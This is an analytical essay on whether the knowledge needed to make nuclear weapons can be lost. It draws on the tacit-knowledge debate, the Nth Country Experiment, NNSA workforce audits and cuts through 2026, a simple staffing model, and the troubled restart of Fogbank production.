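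Finally, there may be cruder ways to make a bomb. Past programmes mostly treated their first bomb as a step towards an arsenal, so they measured extensively and worked hard to avoid failure. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that someone who already had fissile material and did not care much about the result could build a bomb with readily available tools. Teller dismissed this as a myth. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which concluded that terrorists could still build a bomb but would need specialists in several fields, including people with practical experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred the cautious version but admitted that they could not rule out an easier route, because nobody was known to have tried it.

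### Three physicists and a library

The American government had already tried part of it. In 1964, when Pentagon officials were worried about how many more countries would get the bomb, the Livermore laboratory began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the aim was to see whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information. The laboratory chose three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates.

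They started in the university library. When they wanted to test something, they wrote a detailed description of the experiment and sent it through an intermediary to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The three submitted their final design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. They then had to lecture on it to government agencies before anyone would tell them whether it was any good. A Livermore designer finally told them that their bomb, if anyone had built it, would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

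This seriously challenges the view that even a basic design requires years of apprenticeship. The three had no teacher or access to secrets, and finished in about a third of the time that Livermore's veterans thought it took to fully train a designer. Nautilus goes further and concludes that the real obstacle for a new nuclear power is getting fissile material, not scientific know-how.

The experiment cannot support this conclusion, because nobody built the bomb. The British could explain their bomb's components clearly years before they could make them all, and the Soviet team had a proven design from the beginning. Both teams had most of their trouble making the parts, which the three physicists never had to do.

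The three physicists also had more expert help than the story suggests. Livermore's designers did not teach them, but did supply results for the imaginary experiments they proposed. A real newcomer would have to build the equipment, get it to work and interpret the readings, all of which can require tacit knowledge. The laboratory also needed an experienced designer to judge whether the bomb would have worked. If everybody had forgotten how to design a bomb, three bright physicists might produce an equally good design but have nobody who could confirm that it would work.

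The experiment therefore narrows the argument. The tacit knowledge that a country would struggle to replace belongs mostly to people who make things or do experiments, and to designers of weapons much more demanding than a first bomb.

### Knowledge spread across a whole complex

MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly interviewed designers, but Dennis points out that the people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons also had tacit knowledge. According to one source that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the documentation was never exact enough to guarantee a replica, and staff in the production plants learned to work out what the specifications left out. In the early years, the people who had designed the circuits and mechanical parts almost had to be present when the bombs were assembled, because nobody else understood how they worked. For one later warhead, engineers tried several instruments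 for checking a part and found none as good as the human eye.

These gaps matter more when a country rebuilds an old design. Batches of material vary, suppliers go out of business, new safety rules forbid an ingredient, and different people do the work. Someone with a designer's judgement then has to decide whether two weapons built to the same design count as identical.

Coordinating all these people probably takes unwritten knowledge too. MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that the practical problems at wartime Los Alamos were too varied for any individual or small group, so the laboratory had to build a large, complex organisation to solve them. Suppose an inspector finds an unfamiliar stain on a metal part. Somebody has to decide that a chemist should look at it, explain to the chemist what the part does, and turn the chemist's answer into something a designer can use. People learn to do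 this by working together over many years. A newcomer might learn from an organisation chart whom to call, but not which questions that person is good at answering or how much weight to put on a casual "probably fine".

A laboratory can keep this kind of familiarity when a few people retire, but not when everyone leaves at once. A government that closed its laboratories and later rehired the best chemist, machinist and designer would still have to wait for them to learn to work together.

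The uninvention argument depends on a long halt in both design and production, but stewardship in a country that keeps its weapons is only a partial halt. Staff still take old warheads apart, check them for ageing and refurbish them, so they keep practising many of the skills and can teach them to recruits. They may also learn things about ageing that nobody needed to know when new designs kept replacing old ones.

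This weakens a gloomy reading of the accidental version, in which knowledge can only decline as designers retire, but it does not refute the accidental version altogether. Someone can be very good at noticing that a part has changed and still be unable to design a new part, or to say with confidence how the change would affect a nuclear explosion. Laboratories can no longer check that last judgement with a nuclear test. The weapons complex can also lose an important skill in one area while staying open, as the United States discovered when it tried to make the warhead material code-named Fogbank again.

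### From disarmament to intelligence work

People who study disarmament have taken up the argument because they want to know whether disarmament could last. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that a disarmed country could probably rebuild its weapons if it was determined enough. He therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A country that had dismantled its warheads but stored the components could rearm quickly, while one that had also closed its factories and dispersed their staff would find it much harder. In Ritchie's view, even a civil nuclear industry makes rearming easier, although treaties protect every country's right to have one.

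Ritchie describes disarmament as the unmaking of a large system of equipment, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. People have to keep persuading politicians to pay for a weapons complex, training recruits and modernising the buildings, and the complex starts to break down if these efforts weaken. In this account, the loss of tacit knowledge is one of several changes that reinforce each other. Young physicists, for instance, are less likely to learn a skill that their society regards as obsolete. Ritchie acknowledges that his analysis is speculative, since no long-established nuclear power has disarmed.

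Lost knowledge would be a problem for another group of theorists, who propose that countries could give up their weapons and still deter each other because each would know that the others could quickly build new ones. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the modern form of this idea, called "weaponless deterrence", to Jonathan Schell's book *The Abolition* (1984). Weaponless deterrence works only if people remember how to make the weapons. Ford doubted that they would, and Foreign Policy In Focus quotes him as reporting that some experts he interviewed said quickly and reliably rebuilding current American designs "might scarcely be possible at all" for staff who had never built or tested them.

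Uneven forgetting could also be dangerous. Hudson Institute's *nuclear deterrence with unusable weapons* warns that a country that expected to rebuild more slowly than its rival would have a reason to start sooner in a crisis. The country that finished first would then be tempted to attack before the other caught up. Foreign Policy In Focus drew a more hopeful lesson from Ford's evidence, arguing that if old weapons knowledge becomes too rusty to use, the fear that someone will rebuild is a weaker objection to disarmament. But Ford's experts were talking about reproducing sophisticated warheads quickly and reliably, and a frightened government might settle for a much simpler weapon.

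In a 2013 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, Dennis considered countries that have never had the bomb. He concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond. Pakistan may have faced such a delay. If news reports are correct, China gave it blueprints and, in 1982, enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this help did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon.

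Dennis relies on MacKenzie and Spinardi for much of his history, including the Soviet, British and Livermore cases, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. But his conclusion is more modest than theirs and fits the cases better. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had to learn a great deal for themselves, and each succeeded within a decade.

### Which version survives

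The idea that people could permanently lose the ability to make nuclear weapons is wrong, and "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" does not make that claim. A rich country with fissile material, a nuclear power industry and the knowledge that bombs work could very probably make a simple one again, however long the interruption. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that the design would be among the easier parts.

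The qualified version of the argument is plausible if a country shuts all its weapons laboratories and factories for two generations. It would lose both the individual skills and the experience of combining them, and later weapons designers would have to repeat much of the original work. The best evidence is that the Soviet and British teams had to repeat much of it even though they started from an existing design. Two generations is a guess, though, and nothing in the histories shows whether repeating the work would take three years or fifteen.

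The United States has not come close to closing its weapons complex completely, because it has continued to assess and refurbish its existing weapons. The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented by accident is therefore the version that matters to a working laboratory, though it holds in a narrower form than MacKenzie and Spinardi gave it. A country can keep its weapons complex open and still lose the ability to make a particular material, reproduce a particular warhead, or know when an expert's confidence is justified, and it may not discover the loss until it needs the skill.

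## Retirement, budget cuts and hiring gaps in the American workforce

The United States has never closed its weapons complex, so it has lost experienced people gradually, through retirements, rounds of cuts and years when it hired too few replacements. Congress began to worry about this in the 1990s, and official bodies have counted the staff several times since. Their counts cover two workforces that are easy to confuse. Contractors employ most of the staff, including the designers, and a much smaller federal staff at NNSA oversees them. The early warnings were mainly about the contractors' employees, while the cuts that made the news in 2025 affected the federal staff.

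### Counting the contractors

Congress used its defence authorisation act for the 1997 budget year to set up a commission to plan how the Department of Energy could recruit and keep the people it needed to maintain warheads without nuclear tests. It is usually called the Chiles Commission, after its chairman, the retired Navy admiral H. G. Chiles. Its eight members spent a year visiting the laboratories, the factories and the Nevada test site. They compared the department's efforts to recruit and keep staff with those of other laboratories and industries, and asked university students, lecturers and careers officers what they thought of weapons work.

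The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) found that the workforce was ageing and unsure of its future, and that employers had to compete hard for technical recruits. But at least half of its twelve findings were about how the government ran the weapons complex. The Department of Energy had not planned the production of replacement parts in enough detail, so the factories could not tell how many workers they would need. Several sets of officials had overlapping responsibilities. Contractors had too little freedom in personnel matters to compete for good people.

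The commission's first recommendation was that the administration and Congress keep telling weapons staff, clearly and repeatedly, that the country would need their work for a long time. A young physicist considering a trade that takes ten years to learn has good reason to ask whether it will still exist by then. The commission also wanted every site to have a detailed long-term plan for replacing people with critical skills, which are those the contractors list as necessary to maintain the stockpile.

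Six years later, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) examined how the contractors had responded. Staff data from all eight sites showed that about 10,200 people had critical skills in fiscal year 2003, and about 37 percent of them were older than 51. Because the average retirement age was 60, many of these older workers would probably leave within ten years.

The 37 percent was less serious than it may sound, because a site would have many older workers even with steady hiring. If it hired the same number of 25-year-olds every year and they all stayed until they were 60, about a quarter of its staff would be older than 51 at any time. If all of the 37 percent, about 3,800 of 10,200 people, retired over the following decade, the sites would lose about 380 a year, or less than 4 percent of the group.

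Between 2000 and 2003, the sites hired 69 percent more critically skilled people than they lost. Almost all of the 20 stewardship programme managers GAO interviewed thought their sites had the staff they needed and could keep them. GAO concluded that the contractors' strategies were "generally effective".

That conclusion depended on how long a recruit took to train. GAO allowed two to three years of training on the job, which may well be right for a group of 10,200 that included technicians and many kinds of engineer. But warhead designers estimated that someone who started learning their work in 2000 would not be fully trained until about 2010. New staff also waited one to two years for a security clearance, which could be almost as long as GAO allowed for training. Most sites gave them unclassified work in the meantime.

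When GAO looked at the subject again in 2012, it found that NNSA and its contractors still relied mainly on hiring people early in their careers, training them and promoting them, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Security Administration Faces Personnel Shortage* (2012). This had worked well, and good pay had helped keep people, but GAO thought qualified candidates might soon be in short supply. One drawback of the job was having to work in secure areas, where staff could not use social media.

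The next full review, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), covered fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and six contractors that employed about 55,000 people at seven sites. It excluded Savannah River because another part of the Energy Department managed that contract at the time. The contractors had generally met their staffing plans. Their attrition rate, the share of employees who left, was comparable to the government's and well below private industry's, although it jumped in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were leaving their jobs.

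A problem in one group may not show up in an average for 55,000 people. At the Kansas City plant, GAO had already found high attrition among employees with less than five years' service and difficulty filling specialised posts. Losing employees this early is expensive because the plant has paid for much of their training and received little work in return.

GAO also found that NNSA did not collect the contractors' exit surveys or figures on how long certain posts took to fill. Either would have helped officials understand why a contractor was asking for permission to offer better pay. NNSA's guidance listed more than 40 personnel actions that required its approval or review, and some contractors complained about how long this took. NNSA aimed to decide within 60 days but did not formally track whether it did. A quarter of a century earlier, the Chiles Commission had recommended giving contractors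 "greatly expanded latitude and flexibility in personnel matters".

### Counting the federal staff

NNSA had too few federal employees long before 2025. A 2018 study conducted with the government's personnel office found that the agency needed about 320 more, an increase of a fifth (Government Executive, 2024). Attrition was above the federal average between 2013 and 2022. Even so, NNSA kept asking Congress for fewer positions than its own studies recommended.

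GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) counted about 1,800 federal staff at the agency. NNSA had tried to attract more by increasing its outreach and offering incentive payments, but it had not regularly measured the results.

Congress abolished a legal cap on the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) federal staff in fiscal year 2023, and the workforce grew to a peak of 1,991 in late 2024. According to GAO's latest audit, *National Nuclear Security Administration* (October 2026), NNSA responded to presidential directives in early 2025 by limiting hiring and stopping the workforce planning it had begun the year before. By early 2026 it had 236 fewer federal employees, a fall of 11.9 percent, which left 1,755 according to Defense Daily. Most of those who left chose to retire or resign.

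The most detailed account of this audit is Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a post on a small blog about federal agencies. The government's hiring freeze exempted national security posts, but NNSA hired only 35 people in the four quarters from January 2025, while 256 left. The number of staff in occupations that NNSA considers critical to its mission, such as nuclear engineers and contract specialists, fell by 13.6 percent, from 983 to 849, which was slightly faster than the decline among the rest of its staff.

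| Period (budget years) | Group | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 2003 | Contractor staff on weapons programmes | Fell from about 52,000 to about 26,000 | GAO (2005) |
| 2003 | Contractor staff with critical skills | About 10,200, of whom 37 percent were older than 51 | GAO (2005) |
| 2000 to 2003 | Contractor staff with critical skills | 69 percent more people joined than left | GAO (2005) |
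| 2018 to 2022 | All contractor staff at seven sites | Staffing plans generally met; attrition close to government rates | GAO (2024) |
| 2022 | Federal staff | About 1,800 | GAO (2024) |
| Early 2025 | Federal staff | 1,991 | GAO (October 2026) |
| Early 2026 | Federal staff | 1,755 | Defense Daily |

In the contractor rows, the totals for 1992 and 2003 include only people who worked on weapons programmes, whereas the later ones include everyone at a site, so the apparent doubling after 2003 at least partly reflects the change in who was counted. Current totals also disagree, with GAO putting the contractor workforce at about 59,000 in July 2026 and about 70,000 three months later.

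An internal study in 2020 put the ideal size of NNSA's federal workforce at 2,369 full-time posts by 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. By that standard, the agency was short about a quarter of the federal staff it needed, though posts and people are slightly different measures.

### Whom each shock removed

Managers can foresee ordinary retirements years ahead and hire replacements. A sudden cut, a change of employer or a political decision is much harder to plan for, and each tends to remove a different kind of person.

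The cuts of the 1990s were by far the largest. As the table shows, the contractor workforce on weapons programmes halved in eleven years. GAO attributes this to targeted downsizing and the closure of production plants, so much of the loss must have been among production workers. The totals do not show how many designers left. But an organisation shrinking that fast usually hires few young people, which leaves a gap that moves up through the age groups. A physicist Los Alamos might have hired at 28 in 1995 would now be 59 and probably in charge of younger designers.

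The next disruption at the design laboratories was a change of contractor. In 2005, while the Energy Department was inviting bids for the contract to run Los Alamos, which the University of California had always held, GAO warned that some staff might retire early if the new contractor had no link to the university, and that this could affect the laboratory's work. New contractors took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007, and layoffs and pension changes followed. A pension change is especially dangerous for a laboratory that depends on unwritten skill, because a 58-year-old with thirty years of experience may be better off leaving before it takes effect.

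The cuts of 2025 mostly affected the federal employees who oversee the weapons laboratories. On 11 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to prepare for large cuts, and two days later the Energy Department dismissed about 300 NNSA employees (Flatoff, 2025, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*). Employees speaking anonymously in WBHM's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* said that managers had only hours to dismiss hundreds of people, and that some staff lost access to their email as the notices arrived. The administration paused the dismissals the next day and rushed to rehire many of those dismissed.

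Few of these dismissals can have lasted, since only 45 of the 669 departures from NNSA's federal staff that GAO counted since fiscal year 2023 were involuntary, according to Bureaucracy Times. The episode may have done more harm by persuading others to leave or not to apply, but departure statistics don't separate people who resigned because of it from those who resigned for other reasons.

More people left through the deferred resignation programme, which allowed federal employees to resign but stay on full pay, without working, until an agreed date. At NNSA, 112 people accepted, about 44 percent of the 256 who left in the four quarters from January 2025. GAO's *DOE Workforce*, published in November 2026, counted more than 3,000 participants across the Energy Department, or about 19 percent of its staff. NNSA's share was smaller, at about 6 percent of its peak workforce.

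But 84 of the 112 were retiring. An offer like this appeals most to people who already qualify for a pension, so it tends to remove the longest-serving staff first. Employees who retire in the usual way can spend their last six months training a successor, introducing them to the right people and explaining old decisions, but these employees spent that time on leave. The Energy Department paid NNSA's participants $12.8 million for the leave.

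The furlough of October 2025 affected many more people for a much shorter time. Congress had not agreed on a budget, and NNSA had used up the money carried over from the previous year. It sent about 1,400 federal employees home and kept 375 at work, according to The Independent's *Nation's nuclear weapon watchdog agency furloughs 1,400 workers*. NNSA had not furloughed employees in any earlier government shutdown. The employees were to return when the government reopened, so the furlough interrupted their work but did not directly remove any knowledge.

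The furlough could also have interrupted the contractors' work. NNSA planned to review their proposals for putting sites into a "minimum safe" condition, in which staff do only what is necessary to protect life and property. A source told CNN that assembly work at Pantex and Y-12 would be affected first. Technicians there would have missed some practice, but they probably would not have lost much skill during a short stoppage.

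The laboratories did not lose designers directly to the dismissals, the deferred resignations or the furlough, because designers work for contractors. Bureaucracy Times reports that NNSA's Los Alamos field office lost about 18 percent of its staff, but that office employs the federal officials who oversee the laboratory, so the figure does not include the laboratory's own losses.

### What happens when overseers leave

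Losing overseers can still damage the work, because oversight also takes experience. Overseers have to decide, for example, whether to believe a contractor who says a project is going well. An official who has watched several projects run late may recognise early signs of delay in a progress report that looks fine to a newcomer.

NNSA officials told GAO that they had reduced some oversight because they had fewer staff. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) gives the security of nuclear materials as the main example. At one field office, which GAO does not name, the group that oversees security lost about 40 percent of its staff. NNSA's office for environment, safety and health shrank from 79 people to 60.

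Marvin Adams, who ran NNSA's weapons programmes until January 2025, feared that the shortage of officials would eventually delay the delivery of warheads. An NNSA spokesperson said that the reductions "remain manageable". Both comments appear in Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*, a reprint of a 2025 newspaper report. Neither speaker is neutral, since Adams had led the programmes he thought were at risk and the spokesperson was defending the agency's current managers. Warhead programmes take many years, so a delay might not be visible yet. It would also be hard to tell whether a shortage of officials, a late factory or a difficult part had caused it.

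The administrator's plan to hire about 100 federal staff, announced in April 2026, would replace fewer than half of the 236. NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, said in March 2026 that better AI tools would probably let the agency reduce the number of people supporting its work, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce*. Other NNSA officials told GAO that a lack of staff expertise and the rules for classified work limited their use of such tools. GAO had recommended in 2025 that NNSA assess how its reforms would affect the workforce, but the agency had not done so by the time Wolff spoke.

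### How many recruits a small group needs

A simple model shows why a hiring gap can do lasting damage to a small profession. In the model, a laboratory wants to keep a constant number, E, of experienced designers. Recruits take ten years to become experienced, and a fixed share, a, of both recruits and experienced designers leaves each year.

Each year E × a experienced designers leave, so the same number of trainees must finish. Only some recruits last that long. After one year a fraction 1 − a of them remain, and after ten years the fraction is (1 − a)^10. The laboratory therefore has to recruit

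h = E × a / (1 − a)^10

people every year. For E = 50, which is one of the estimates of how many good designers the country had in the late 1980s, the model gives these results:

| | 5 percent leave each year | 10 percent leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced designers who leave each year | 2.5 | 5 |
| Share of recruits who finish training | 60 percent | 35 percent |
| Recruits needed each year | About 4 | About 14 |
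| Trainees at any one time | About 34 | About 93 |
| Experienced designers left after five years in which nobody finishes training | About 39 | About 30 |

When attrition doubles, the laboratory needs more than three times as many recruits, because it has twice as many experienced people to replace and a much smaller share of recruits stay long enough to replace them. At 5 percent attrition, there are three experienced designers for every two trainees, so each trainee can get a good deal of attention. At 10 percent, there are almost two trainees for every experienced designer, who must also do the laboratory's normal work. Training would probably become slower or worse, an effect the model does not include.

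The number of recruits needed also depends heavily on the length of training. If training took three years, as GAO assumed for critical skills in general, the laboratory would need only about three recruits a year at 5 percent attrition and seven at 10 percent. Short training periods may explain why sites can cope with attrition among many of their other workers.

A hiring gap takes ten years to reduce the number of experienced designers. If the laboratory stops recruiting today, people already in training will continue to finish for a decade, and the number will stay at 50. After that, five years without anyone finishing would leave about 39, at 5 percent attrition. Normal recruitment replaces the missing eleven so slowly that half the shortfall remains more than thirteen years later. Managers could hire extra people to catch up, but those recruits would also need ten years to train.

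Losing ten experienced designers at once, for example to an early retirement offer, does almost as much damage as the whole five-year hiring gap. The hiring gap is harder to notice because a post that nobody advertised in 1996 doesn't appear in the departure figures.

The model also gives a rough idea of how many test-experienced designers might remain, since nobody has been able to join that group since 1992. If there were 70 then, the higher of the estimates from the late 1980s, and 5 percent left each year, about 12 would still be working in 2026. At 10 percent, there would be about two. These figures are only illustrative. The old estimates covered only people whom senior colleagues considered experienced or good designers, so they probably omitted some juniors who had just taken a first design through a test. But assuming a constant attrition rate overstates how many are still working,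 because anyone who was 40 in 1992 is now 74.

Real laboratories are more flexible than the model. They can hire mid-career staff, move physicists from related work, or ask retired staff for advice. Designers also become useful well before they are fully trained. All of this reduces the damage from a hiring gap, but most of these staffing options depend on someone having kept a supply of nearly trained people somewhere else.

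### Were the warnings justified?

Officials have warned for more than 25 years that the weapons workforce could collapse, but it has not. In the early 2000s, the contractors hired more critically skilled people than they lost, and two decades later they were generally meeting their staffing plans. An outsider could reasonably conclude that the Chiles Commission had exaggerated the danger.

The warning was conditional, which weakens that conclusion. According to GAO, the commission said that the department could have difficulty keeping the stockpile safe and reliable unless it acted quickly. NNSA and its contractors then acted. Sandia, for example, offered more than 1,200 internships a year and sent recruiting teams to 22 universities. NNSA provided extra money for recruitment bonuses and made part of each contractor's bonus depend on having enough critically skilled staff. The good figures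 for 2003 may therefore show that the warning worked, but this is hard to establish because there is no second American weapons complex where the warning was ignored.

A more serious problem is that the statistics mostly covered workers other than experienced designers. The critical skills workforce numbered about 10,200 people in 2003, while there had been about 70 experienced designers at the end of the 1980s. If all 70 had left in the same year, the total would have fallen by less than 1 percent. GAO's review fairly tested whether the sites could fill their posts, but it could not have detected the loss that worried the designers most.

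Average age is also misleading because it can fall while a laboratory loses experience. Suppose a group of ten has five people aged 60 with 35 years' experience each and five aged 40 with ten years each. Their average age is 50, and their average experience is 22.5 years. If the five older people retired and the laboratory promptly replaced them with newcomers aged 28, the average age would drop to 34 and every post would be full, so the problem of an "ageing workforce" would appear to be solved. But average experience would have fallen to five years, and nobody in the group would have more than ten.

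A laboratory whose five specialists are all 60 will lose much less expertise when they retire if each has spent a decade working with a successor. Managers need to know how many people can do a particular job without supervision, when they are likely to leave, and how many trainees will be ready by then. They need these figures for each small speciality, because a surplus of computer scientists does not help if the last good radiochemist is about to retire.

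In 2022 an NNSA review recommended a long-term plan for the science and engineering behind stewardship, covering both facilities and people. In July 2024 the agency finished an internal twenty-year plan that ranked 46 facility investments by importance and by how soon NNSA would need them. The sites also submitted initial estimates of the staff they would need. But GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026) found that NNSA had not fully assessed the funding required for those staff and had no plans to do so. Officials said they had focused on facilities to meet a deadline for another document.

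That choice is understandable because a new laboratory building takes years to approve, and a missed deadline might have delayed it. But by the designers' estimates, training a specialist can take as long as planning and constructing a large building. GAO recommended that NNSA properly analyse its workforce needs, and the agency responded with a list of planned steps. If NNSA follows them, it may find out which specialities are running short while the people who can teach them are still at work.

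## What it took to recover lost manufacturing knowledge

People at a weapons plant discover what knowledge has been lost when they have to make something again after a long break. Staff numbers cannot show this. The United States has tried to restart production of Fogbank, a classified material, and of plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. Both efforts ran late, but lost knowledge explains much more of the trouble with Fogbank than with pits.

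### Fogbank

In the 1980s, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made a material called Fogbank for the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The government has never said what Fogbank is. Y-12 kept few records of how to make it. The production buildings closed in the 1990s, and demolition crews left only a pilot plant, with a few machines for making test quantities. In 2000 NNSA began a life extension programme for the W76 and needed new Fogbank, but almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The fullest public account is GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an unclassified summary of a secret audit.

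NNSA anticipated the problem and listed Fogbank among the highest risks to the programme. It planned to build a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

The new facility was due to start work in March 2005 but was about a year late. It was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle the dispute. Work at the pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. NNSA paid for some more pilot plant work in 2004, but less than it had planned.

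NNSA gave up on the substitute for Fogbank in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

The Navy trusted Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests, and the simulation codes at Los Alamos were not good enough to show that a substitute would behave exactly like it. Before 1992 the laboratory could have tried the substitute in a nuclear test in Nevada. Once testing had stopped, copying the old material looked like the safer choice, so it became more important to know how to make it.

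In March 2007, staff discovered problems with the final batches of new Fogbank. NNSA launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the laboratories and factories, but the agency still missed its September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead. By NNSA's account, successful Fogbank production began in spring 2008. The first refurbished warhead followed in September 2008.

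### What the $69 million paid for

GAO found that the Fogbank problems had cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year. Only $22 million of that went on solving the production problems, though people often quote the whole figure as the price of forgetting how to make Fogbank. NNSA spent another $23 million on the substitute, which it had returned to in 2007 as a backup. The remaining $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant on standby in the 2008 budget year, which included keeping its technicians in practice while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble. Some popular accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the substitute twice.

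The $69 million was also an overrun, so it excludes whatever NNSA had always expected to spend on the new facility and on relearning the process, and is a poor measure of what the lost knowledge cost. It was a little over 2 percent of the $2.9 billion that NNSA then expected to spend on the whole W76 refurbishment.

The delay meant the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited. NNSA planned to make up the lost time by producing more warheads each year, which left less room for further mistakes.

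### An ingredient nobody knew about

Los Alamos explained the failures in 2009 in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a short article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The new team had run into production failures much like those the original makers had noted. Investigators traced them to an impurity that the old process had left in the material and the new, cleaner process removed. A later stage of production depended on the impurity, but nobody had written this down, and nobody had tested for the impurity or controlled it. The team then worked out how much of it was necessary, added it deliberately and checked the amount.

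This was not tacit knowledge. Suppose a baker's bread rises well because of minerals in the local tap water, and nobody has noticed. An apprentice who works beside the baker for ten years will learn to make equally good bread there. If the apprentice then opens a bakery in another town, the loaves will fail, and the old baker could come and watch and still not know why, because the baker's tacit skill doesn't include the fact about the water.

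Complete records of Fogbank production would not have shown that the impurity mattered, and neither would the most careful interview with a retiring worker. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninvention concerns knowledge that dies with the people who have it, but nobody had ever known about the impurity's role. The article's title is therefore slightly wrong, since the team discovered the explanation rather than regaining it. Y-12 now understands the material better than it did when production was routine.

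While Y-12 kept repeating the same production steps, it also kept repeating the lucky accident, so the gap in its knowledge did no harm. Such a gap is especially hard to diagnose during a restart, because the building, equipment, suppliers, safety rules and staff all change at once, and any of these changes might be responsible when a batch fails.

Y-12 had probably lost some ordinary skill as well. According to GAO, the extra work at the pilot plant showed that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the finished material. Experienced staff may well have known about these techniques and might have saved the new team some time. They might also have recognised the later failures from the 1980s and known which explanations to rule out, even if they could not have identified the right one.

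The article was Los Alamos's account of its own success, and classification prevents outsiders from checking much of it.

### Eroded expertise or poor management?

The episode became public during a debate about the future of the stockpile. Supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design, said old warheads contained too many materials the country could no longer reproduce. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that the trouble with Fogbank served as a reason for building new warheads instead of repeatedly refurbishing old ones.

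Journalists drew similar conclusions about the workforce. Ralph Vartabedian wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the delay appeared to confirm long-standing fears about "an erosion of technical expertise" as Cold War staff retired. In the *Washington Post*, Walter Pincus blamed the refurbishment system, old facilities and a shortage of trained workers.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that was sceptical of new weapons, disputed both articles. Its *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), published that June, said GAO had shown that NNSA had managed the programme terribly, not that technical expertise was lacking. GAO did blame management, but it also reported that NNSA "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make Fogbank. Two months later, the group's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) took the more defensible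 position that poor management had "as much, if not more" to do with the problems.

NNSA said that it "did not lose the recipe" and had met the normal difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, though it admitted that retirements had complicated the work. Its statement is reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The impurity makes this denial more plausible than it may have seemed at the time, because a plant can follow a recipe faithfully and still fail if the recipe was never complete. But GAO had found that few records existed, and NNSA did not explain in its answer what the recipe consisted of.

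Lost knowledge made a long period of relearning necessary, and poor management used up half the time set aside for it. In 2000, NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process in the new facility. The facility started about a year late, in roughly the spring of 2006, and produced usable Fogbank in the spring of 2008, so relearning took about as long as NNSA had predicted. GAO also observed that the facility's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's.

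This calculation is rough because the pilot plant had already given staff some practice and Code Blue brought in more people than the original plan assumed. With a little less luck, the search for the impurity might also have taken another year. Even so, the GAO report doesn't support the claim that the country had become unable to make its old materials, or the claim that expertise didn't matter. The late building would have mattered less if there had been an experienced crew and a working process, and the missing crew might not have delayed the warhead at all if the building had opened on time.

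Nuclear Watch New Mexico, by contrast, understates the difficulty when it says that all NNSA needed was to give Fogbank "some emphasis". The first warhead was a year late even though NNSA gave Fogbank a great deal of emphasis under Code Blue.

GAO's audit also covered a refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which used a plastic that NNSA no longer made. NNSA spent $11 million more than planned on a replacement that would not hold its shape. The replacement was only meant to meet a 1960s military requirement that the armed forces no longer needed but did not formally change until March 2006. NNSA then reused the original plastic, some of it from bombs it was dismantling, without relearning how to make it. The programme finished on time mainly because the government had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

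Old stock has covered other production gaps for much longer. For two decades NNSA relied on a limited supply of binary alloy, a warhead material. In November 2026 it approved Y-12 to make the alloy again, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). Before the approval, Los Alamos and Livermore evaluated both the manufacturing process and the finished material. Evaluating both is sensible after Fogbank, where the process had an effect that nobody had specified. But the announcement doesn't say how much the restart cost or how long it took, so it is hard to tell whether NNSA has become better at restarting lost production.

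GAO eventually closed two of its 2009 recommendations because NNSA had not carried them out. One was to set realistic schedules with time for unexpected technical problems, and the other was to coordinate new factories with the warhead programmes that needed them. In its explanation, GAO cited continuing trouble with facilities for nearly every kind of warhead material, including pits.

### Restarting pit production

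The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits in large numbers during the Cold War. The FBI raided it in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes, and production stopped that year. The plant still had a full and experienced workforce at the time, so the country lost the skill only after production had ended.

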